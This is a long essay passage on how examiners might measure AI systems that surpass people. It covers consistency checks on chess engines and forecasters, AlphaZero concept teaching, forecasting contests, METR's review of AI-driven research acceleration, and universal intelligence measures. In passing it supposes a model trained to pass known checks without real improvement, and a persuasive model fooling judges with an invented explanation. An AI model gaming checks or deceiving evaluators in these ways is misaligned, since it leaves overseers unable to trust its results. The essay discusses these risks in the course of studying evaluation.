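Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a method that needs neither an opponent nor an answer key. A consistency check is a test of whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. It begins with two relations that people can verify, P and Q. If some questions are related by P, then their true answers must be related by Q, whatever those answers are. A system f passes if

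P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In chess, for example, x₁ might be a position with White to move, and x₂ the same position with the two sides' pieces exchanged and Black to move. The player to move must have the same chance of winning in both. An examiner who doesn't know who is winning can still reject a program that gives that player a 90% chance in one position and a 40% chance in the other.

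Fluri and colleagues tried four checks on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. One check exchanged the sides, and another rotated or reflected boards that had no pawns and no castling. The other two compared the evaluation before and after a move that should leave it about the same, either the only legal move or the one Leela recommended. Leela scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

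| Check | Positions tested | Differed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but still occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%). Leela's estimate of the winning chances changed by up to 69 percentage points when positions were rotated or exchanged. When two estimates differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by 34 points or more, though the check cannot show which. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero once the move was made.

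Searching eight times as many positions cut Leela's failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for Stockfish, which was much more consistent when researchers repeated an earlier test with deeper searches. For each position, there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. A failure may therefore reflect a short search more than a lasting flaw. But random testing misses failures. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to look for bad cases, it found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

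General language models did far worse. Hu and colleagues asked six of them to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. Many of the other answers were false claims that the rotated position was illegal.

The method also works outside games. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even though people may disagree about who deserves bail.

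Forecasts can be checked against the rules of probability before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and also a 60% chance that they will not. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those prices would pay $1.20 and get back $1. GPT-4 broke this rule by more than 20 points on 10.9% of the questions. On a harder check, which compared the chance of one event given another with the reverse, it had large violations on 58.8%.

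The researchers then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on the harder check did not improve. This was a small experiment on an old model, but it suggests that developers could train a system to pass known checks without making its beliefs more coherent in general.

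A failed check proves that the system has made an error. It does not prove that the system is worse than people, who are also inconsistent, and Leela would beat any human critic of its evaluations. Passing proves much less, because a system can be consistent without being accurate. A program that rated every chess position a draw would pass all four chess checks, and a forecaster who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would satisfy both the rule about opposites and the harder check. Consistency checks can therefore establish a minimum for a system's errors, but not a maximum.

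### What people have learned from the better player

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out whether a superior program contains knowledge that people can learn. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers compared activity in its neural network during lines of play it preferred with activity during inferior lines. They treated each pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred lines as a possible concept.

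They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To count as teachable, a concept had to be one that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To count as new, a concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which removed about a quarter of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. They first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

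| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it immediately. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead.

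The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero. The only evidence that those moves were good is AlphaZero's record in games. The results also don't show how much of its knowledge people could learn, because the researchers kept only the concepts that looked easiest to teach.

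In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used the Go program KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Ratings could not have shown this because they measure only the differences between players, which stay the same when everyone improves together.

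The professionals did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored clearly worse than familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality, but about 85% of that gap disappeared afterwards.

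A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while others did. The review puts the overall gain at about two percentage points per decision within two years of the first free program, with younger players gaining more.

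In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. This dependence increased in professional games, bringing them closer to the programs' style, and peaked in 2016 to 2019. But the rise began after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Human error rates still climb as the fights accumulate, which suggests that people have adopted the style without fully mastering it.

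### Recognising move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Schut and colleagues treat the move as a leading example of knowledge found in a machine but not in people.

The low probability that a professional would play the move is not evidence that it was good. The board had about 325 empty points, and a professional would almost never play on most of them, usually because those moves would be bad. AlphaGo's win is also weak evidence, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and would probably have won that one with a more ordinary move.

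A strong player's reputation is also not enough to show that its moves are good. In the fourth game of the same match, AlphaGo answered Lee's unexpected 78th move with a mistake and lost. An observer who had learned from move 37 to trust its odd choices might have looked for a deep plan behind that mistake, and might also have admired KataGo's gift of two stones. Kasparov made the opposite error in 1997, when he found Deep Blue's play in one game so sophisticated that he accused IBM of cheating.

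People can test a single move by playing many games from the same position, half with that move and half with the best human alternative. If the move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, they would need about 10,000 games with each move to detect the difference reliably, and only machines can play that many. Weaker players might also misjudge the move because they do not know how to follow it up, just as AlphaZero's bishop move makes little sense to someone who would never give up the queen.

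Teaching the idea to people would allow a more independent test. Researchers could divide equally rated grandmasters into two groups, show one group AlphaZero's solutions and the other ordinary training puzzles, and have the groups play each other from suitable positions. If the first group won more often, the results would be evidence for the idea without relying on AlphaZero's own evaluation.

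## Forecasts, discoveries and other results that the world itself grades

Outside games, events can sometimes settle a test as clearly as the final count settles a game of Go. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to an airport. He can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, even though he cannot predict the friend's turns.

The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty in his fiction, because an author cannot work out the thoughts of a character more intelligent than the author. Yampolskiy (2019), who quotes Vinge, argues that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Someone who could always predict a stronger chess player's moves could play those moves and be just as strong. An examiner can still set a goal in advance, let the machine pursue it by any method, and check whether it achieves it.

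### How small a target the machine hit

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this idea into a measure. The examiner ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the machine wants them, and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

An outcome in the best millionth of all possibilities scores about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the share of possibilities that are at least that good.

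The score depends heavily on which outcomes the examiner counts as possible. Suppose a van has to visit ten addresses and return to its depot, which it can do in 3,628,800 different orders. The shortest route is equally short in reverse, so two orders are that good, and a machine that finds one of them scores about 21 bits. A dispatcher might dismiss most of the orders as absurd and count only 1,000, and then the same route scores about 9 bits. With twenty addresses and every order counted, the shortest route scores about 60 bits, even though an ordinary laptop can find it. As one commenter on the post complained, the score seems to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else.

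Nobody could even list the possible outcomes of a plan to end a civil war. Yudkowsky accepts that people cannot calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods with.

Luck and resources also affect the score. A machine that tries a million outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits without any insight. Another commenter pointed out that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence means achieving such goals efficiently and in many different domains, and he has suggested dividing the score by the resources used. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* thinks the measure already accounts for resources, because a machine that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing. That penalises failure, but two machines that reach the same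 outcome still get the same score, even if one used far more time or memory.

The examiner must also record the goal beforehand. Any given sequence of thirty coin flips has less than one chance in a billion of occurring, so anyone who decides afterwards that the sequence was the machine's goal will credit the machine with 30 bits.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky has also described a way to compare a system with people that does not require a list of outcomes. He calls a system efficient, relative to a group of people, if they cannot predict the direction of its errors. For example, a machine might estimate next year's visitor numbers for 400 museums, each time giving the figure it considers equally likely to be too high or too low. Nearly every estimate will be wrong, so the museums' curators are tested only on whether they can predict which will be too high and which too low.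 If they are right about 240 of the 400, they know something the machine has missed, because guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts.

A weak machine usually fails this test, because people who know more than it does can see which way its estimates are wrong. If the curators do no better than chance at this, they have nothing useful to add to the estimates. But the test cannot show how far above them the machine is, since a machine that merely combined the curators' knowledge well would also pass. The results also take a year to arrive.

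Prices in prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, seem to come close to this kind of efficiency. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, shows them the market price on some questions before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough results to analyse, 442 had scored worse than the price they had seen, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

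A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On the market questions, parity is weak evidence of equal skill, because a machine and a person who both copied the market price would get the same score.

### The 2026 forecasting contests

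A forecaster's score means little unless other forecasters have answered the same questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, someone who is always right about whether the sun will rise has not shown any skill. Scores on the same questions show only which forecasters are better than others.

The Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. When the cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, no AI had won it before.

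De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such contests closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head competitions. The earlier results of Metaculus's own bots show one reason for caution, which is that a bot has an advantage over most of the field, whatever its skill, because it can answer more of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of these bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group, so everyone who beat it had answered most of the questions.

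Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The organisers combine each team's probabilities, usually by taking the median, and hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the winning margin is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome.

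| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

These figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals would lead by 20 points if they gave 61% to outcomes that the bots gave 50%. Anyone who had seen only the first four seasons might have concluded that the bots were falling behind. The latest lead could easily be chance. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really have been several points better.

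The result also depends on how Metaculus chose the teams. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

The bots' success may come more from the amount of research they do than from insight. De Neufville writes that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. His company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This research makes its forecasts more useful, but it does not show that the system can draw conclusions that people could not draw from the same evidence. Both sides of the comparison also mix human and machine work, because programmers build the bots and choose their sources, and the best human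 forecasters already use AI for research.

### How chance hides a better forecaster

Suppose each event in a contest really has a 70% chance of happening. The organisers score each forecast by its squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% will have an average error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.2100,

and one who says 65% will have an average error of

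0.7 × 0.35² + 0.3 × 0.65² = 0.2125.

The better forecaster leads by only 0.0025 per question on average, but on any single question gains 0.0325 or loses 0.0675, depending on whether the event happens. The standard deviation of these gains and losses is about 0.046, so the average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 1,300 questions. The table shows how quickly this number changes with the size of the weaker forecaster's mistake.

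| Weaker forecaster says | Average lead of the one who says 70% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0400 | 84 |
| 60% | 0.0100 | about 340 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | about 1,300 |
| 69% | 0.0001 | about 34,000 |

The professionals answered 99 of the questions in the spring 2026 contest. At that rate, with three contests a year, 1,300 questions would take more than four years, and by then hardly anyone would still be using the same models. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. One late scandal could affect the answers to all twenty questions about an election, and those questions would then provide much less information than twenty questions about separate events.

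If a 70% forecast reflects pure chance, no forecaster, however intelligent, can average a Brier score below 0.21 (lower is better) over many such questions. Two machines that both knew everything knowable about the events would tie, even if one was far more capable at everything else. Nobody knows where this limit is for real events, because a 70% forecast may reflect people's ignorance rather than pure chance.

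A machine that knew much more than people would be easy to detect. If two thirds of events have a 90% chance and the rest have a 30% chance, people who cannot tell the two groups apart and say 70% to everything will have an average error of 0.21. A machine that can tell them apart will have an average error of 0.13, and about 36 questions are enough to detect the difference. The near tie in summer 2026 is therefore good evidence that the best bots were not far better than the professionals at forecasting those questions. It is much weaker evidence about events decades away, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050.

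### Rediscovering a theory from old knowledge

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of discovery that would not require such a wait. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by about 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The researchers already know the theory, so they could grade the system's answer, which it could not have memorised from its training data. The system could also check its own work as Einstein did, against a discrepancy that astronomers already knew about. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

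A shortage of old text makes the test hard to run. In late 2025, a group that included researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text from before set cutoff dates, the earliest being 1913. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens (word fragments), while leading models learn from many trillions. The group wanted to study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to rediscover physics. A model this small would almost certainly fail Hassabis's test, and we would learn little from its failure about what a more capable system could do with the same knowledge.

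A success could be misleading too. A lecture from 1908 may survive in a 1925 edition with a footnote about relativity, and a few such footnotes among billions of words would be hard to find. The examiners could also give too much away in the question. If they asked for a theory in which gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, they would be supplying an idea that Einstein had in 1907. (Einstein had help as well, since his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces.)

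A system is more likely to succeed by luck if it makes many attempts. If 10,000 copies of the system each propose a theory, and an examiner who knows the answer picks out the right one, the success depends partly on the examiner's knowledge. A fair test would make the system choose a single theory before anyone marked it.

Even if the system succeeded fairly, it would only have matched Einstein on this one problem. If it skipped general relativity and found a deeper theory, examiners who compared its equations with Einstein's might mark them wrong. Owen and Bye avoided this in their experiment by measuring how well each training technique worked, so a model that found a better technique than the human authors did could have scored more than 100%.

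At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said such a model would probably convince him, and Altman accepted that as the test. Physicists have spent most of a century looking for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics.

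If a machine is asked for a theory of quantum gravity, the answer cannot have leaked, but checking it could take a long time. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle collider, so a theory could agree with every existing measurement and still be wrong. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit immediately, but astronomers did not test its prediction about the bending of starlight until 1919, and physicists first detected the gravitational waves it predicted in 2015.

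Deutsch's condition that the model explain how it reached a theory would help to rule out a lucky guess. But people would have to judge the explanation, and a persuasive model could fool them with an invented one. They would still need an experiment to find out whether the theory was true.

### Whether discoveries are coming faster

Researchers can also count smaller discoveries and look for a sudden rise. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) did this for software security, mathematics and algorithms.

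The clearest change was in the number of reported security flaws. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, they rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, they rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI had demonstrably found 18 of those. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, although some of the most famous problems were solved only later in the year.

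Progress in algorithms had not clearly sped up. The chess engine Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration, and none of the gains came from AI. People had already used AI to set a record in a contest to train an image-recognition program quickly, but the improvement was not unusually large for that contest.

These counts depend on effort and money as well as ability, so the number of reported flaws may have risen mainly because people spent far more on looking for them. The counts are also a poor measure of importance. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 were in the lowest category of severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly, but attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the importance of the new discoveries may become clear only later.

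Many of the people involved reported giving the AI only general instructions and no expert advice. *How much has discovery accelerated?* warns that expertise may still have gone into training the model, choosing the problem and checking the answer.

Secrecy could explain the flat results for algorithms. AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about faster training methods, so progress inside the companies could have sped up without appearing in public records.

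### AI that speeds up AI research

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design even better machines. An early sign of such a machine would be a company's models making its own research much faster. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff examined results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

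METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

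The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offered two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All the estimates treat points on the index as equal steps in capability, which nobody has established.

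An acceleration would not by itself show that AI had caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of capability were rising faster, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had released the first of these well before October 2025, so they are less likely to explain a change after that date. But Anthropic's researchers could have made a similar advance largely without AI's help.

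Outsiders cannot settle this, because they have not seen the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said that the information could speed up other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

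Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

1. Suppose growth in computing power and better algorithms normally contribute half of the progress each. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output depends on the square root of each. To triple the output without more computing power for experiments, the researchers must do nine times as much work.

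Cotra uses a range of two to three in the first step, which gives four to nine in the second. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, but she calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that does not make people better at estimating their own speed.

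Even a tenfold increase would not show that the models think better than the best researchers. Thousands of copies that each write ordinary code quickly could save a lot of time while people still choose which ideas to pursue. Cotra replies that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If she is right, the models have an advantage over a human organisation in at least this kind of work, but that advantage could be speed alone. Examiners could test this by giving people and models the same computing budget and several months on the same research problem, then comparing the techniques they produce.

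Outside assessments can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published it on November 5, almost four months later.

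## Measures of intelligence that do not refer to humans

Cotra judged AI's contribution to research by asking whether a company could have matched it by hiring people. Nearly every test described so far also depends on people for its questions, its scale or its judges. Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence for anything that acts, from a fly to a machine far above the human level. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions, summarised them as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

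### The length of the shortest program

An average over infinitely many environments has to give some of them more weight than others. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A sequence of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. A sequence of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion bits, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length. There are 2^n sequences of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

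The length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program written for one reference machine will run on another if a translator is added, so an object's complexities on the two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters for a sequence of a trillion bits, but it can matter a great deal for a short one.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all sequences in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed that sequence, so the sequence's complexity could not be above a million bits. People can still find upper limits, because a sequence's complexity is no greater than the length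 of any program that prints it.

### The Legg-Hutter measure, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win. Examiners use rewards because they cannot assume that a machine, any more than a rat, will understand instructions. But an agent may then do badly only because it never worked out what the task was.

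The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's rules, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. Σ adds up the weighted rewards for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

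Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. An agent that habitually preferred such complicated rules would do badly in most simple environments and get a low score.

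As a toy example, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent did not press it last time. The third is a complicated board game. One agent is a simple learner that keeps track of which actions have recently been rewarded. The other is a game program that plays the board game perfectly and presses buttons at random. The environments' complexities are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic easy.

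| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Learner's weighted reward | Game program's reward | Game program's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| Switching buttons pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.0500 | 0.5 | 0.0313 |
| Board game | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.0039 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.2754** | | **0.1602** |

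The learner ranks higher even though it plays the board game very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank a simple learner above Deep Blue, which would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

The measure has no human ceiling because it uses no answer key or human scores. However capable an agent is, there are more complex environments in which a better agent could earn more reward. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to calculate Kolmogorov complexities, which no algorithm can do in general.

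Legg and Hutter did not know how high people would score on this scale. They suspected that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

Nobody can work out an agent's exact score either. The examiner would have to calculate K for each environment, try infinitely many environments, and wait for ever in some of them to see the total reward. Practical tests must therefore use a sample of environments and a substitute for K.

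### From letter puzzles to a test for any subject

José Hernández-Orallo had already developed a test of this kind, the C-test, in the late 1990s. It consists of letter sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, for which the candidate supplies the next letter. The answer here is g, because the sequence alternates between two series, a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The difficulty of a question is the length of the shortest program for the sequence plus the logarithm of its running time. A computer can calculate this quantity, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that runs for too long cannot be the best one. Hernández-Orallo also required each sequence to have one explanation much simpler than any other, so that the answer would depend less on the reference machine.

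*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) reports that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The researchers had planned to give the C-test to machines too. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could get respectable scores on IQ tests, and such a program could also be specialised for the C-test's letter sequences. Extending the C-test to higher levels of difficulty also takes a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of a program only 15 symbols long meant running more than 2 trillion programs, so in practice the examiners' computing power limits how difficult the test can be.

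*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test in which the subject acts instead of only predicting. It was meant to work for people, animals and any machine anyone might build, at any speed and any level of intelligence. They called it an anytime test because examiners can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer they continue. The test adapts to the subject, soon giving a capable one harder environments, so it can avoid saturation for as long as it can generate harder environments.

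Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted which environments could be used. An environment that always gives the same reward cannot distinguish between agents, so the agent's actions must always be able to affect the rewards. An agent that acts at random must average zero reward, because otherwise a good score might only mean that the environment gives high rewards even for random actions.

### Twenty people against a table of numbers

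Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that did not adapt. The player moves around a network of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil each repeat a fixed series of moves, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively in the cells they visit. The player can see the whole network but has to work out which character is which. Each test had seven exercises totalling 350 moves and took a person about 20 minutes.

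The test compared 20 researchers, teachers and doctoral students from a university department with Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could easily produce this difference. The people could really have been slightly better, but not much better.

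Hardly anyone would say that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. It cannot read a sentence, and nothing it learns in one exercise helps it in the next. A test that gives both the same score either omits most of what people mean by intelligence or measures it badly. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent either, and concluded that their test was probably not general enough.

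The researchers offered several explanations. The environments were so small that a table could cover every situation. Good and Evil never responded to the player, so social skill wasn't needed. People could not use what they had learned in one exercise to do better in the next. Q-learning also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions, and used the best. But they thought the most fundamental problem might be that the mathematics favours simple patterns and makes rich interaction impossible. They proposed giving more weight to environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social ability.

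These are reasonable explanations, and the prototype was far simpler than the test Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues knew that something was wrong only because they were already sure that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. They used people to check a test that was not supposed to refer to people. If two machines far above the human level scored the same, nobody would have the prior knowledge to tell whether the machines were equally intelligent or the test was faulty.

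One could also accept the result. Legg and Hutter allowed that people might not do very well on their measure, and perhaps people are no better than a simple program at finding patterns in unfamiliar networks. But in that case the measure describes something quite different from the abilities Good and Bostrom had in mind.

### Random programs as exam questions

Legg and Veness (2011) stayed closer to the original definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated environments by choosing random symbols in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. Each added symbol makes a program less likely to appear, so random sampling gives simple environments more weight without the need to calculate K. They called the resulting measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

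Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each environment twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

The researchers tested six agents, most of them in 10,000 environments each. When the agents had 100,000 turns per environment, they ranked as expected. The random agent came last, three versions of Q-learning ranked above it in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, came first. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly at first. Its score rose consistently when it had more computing time to plan its moves.

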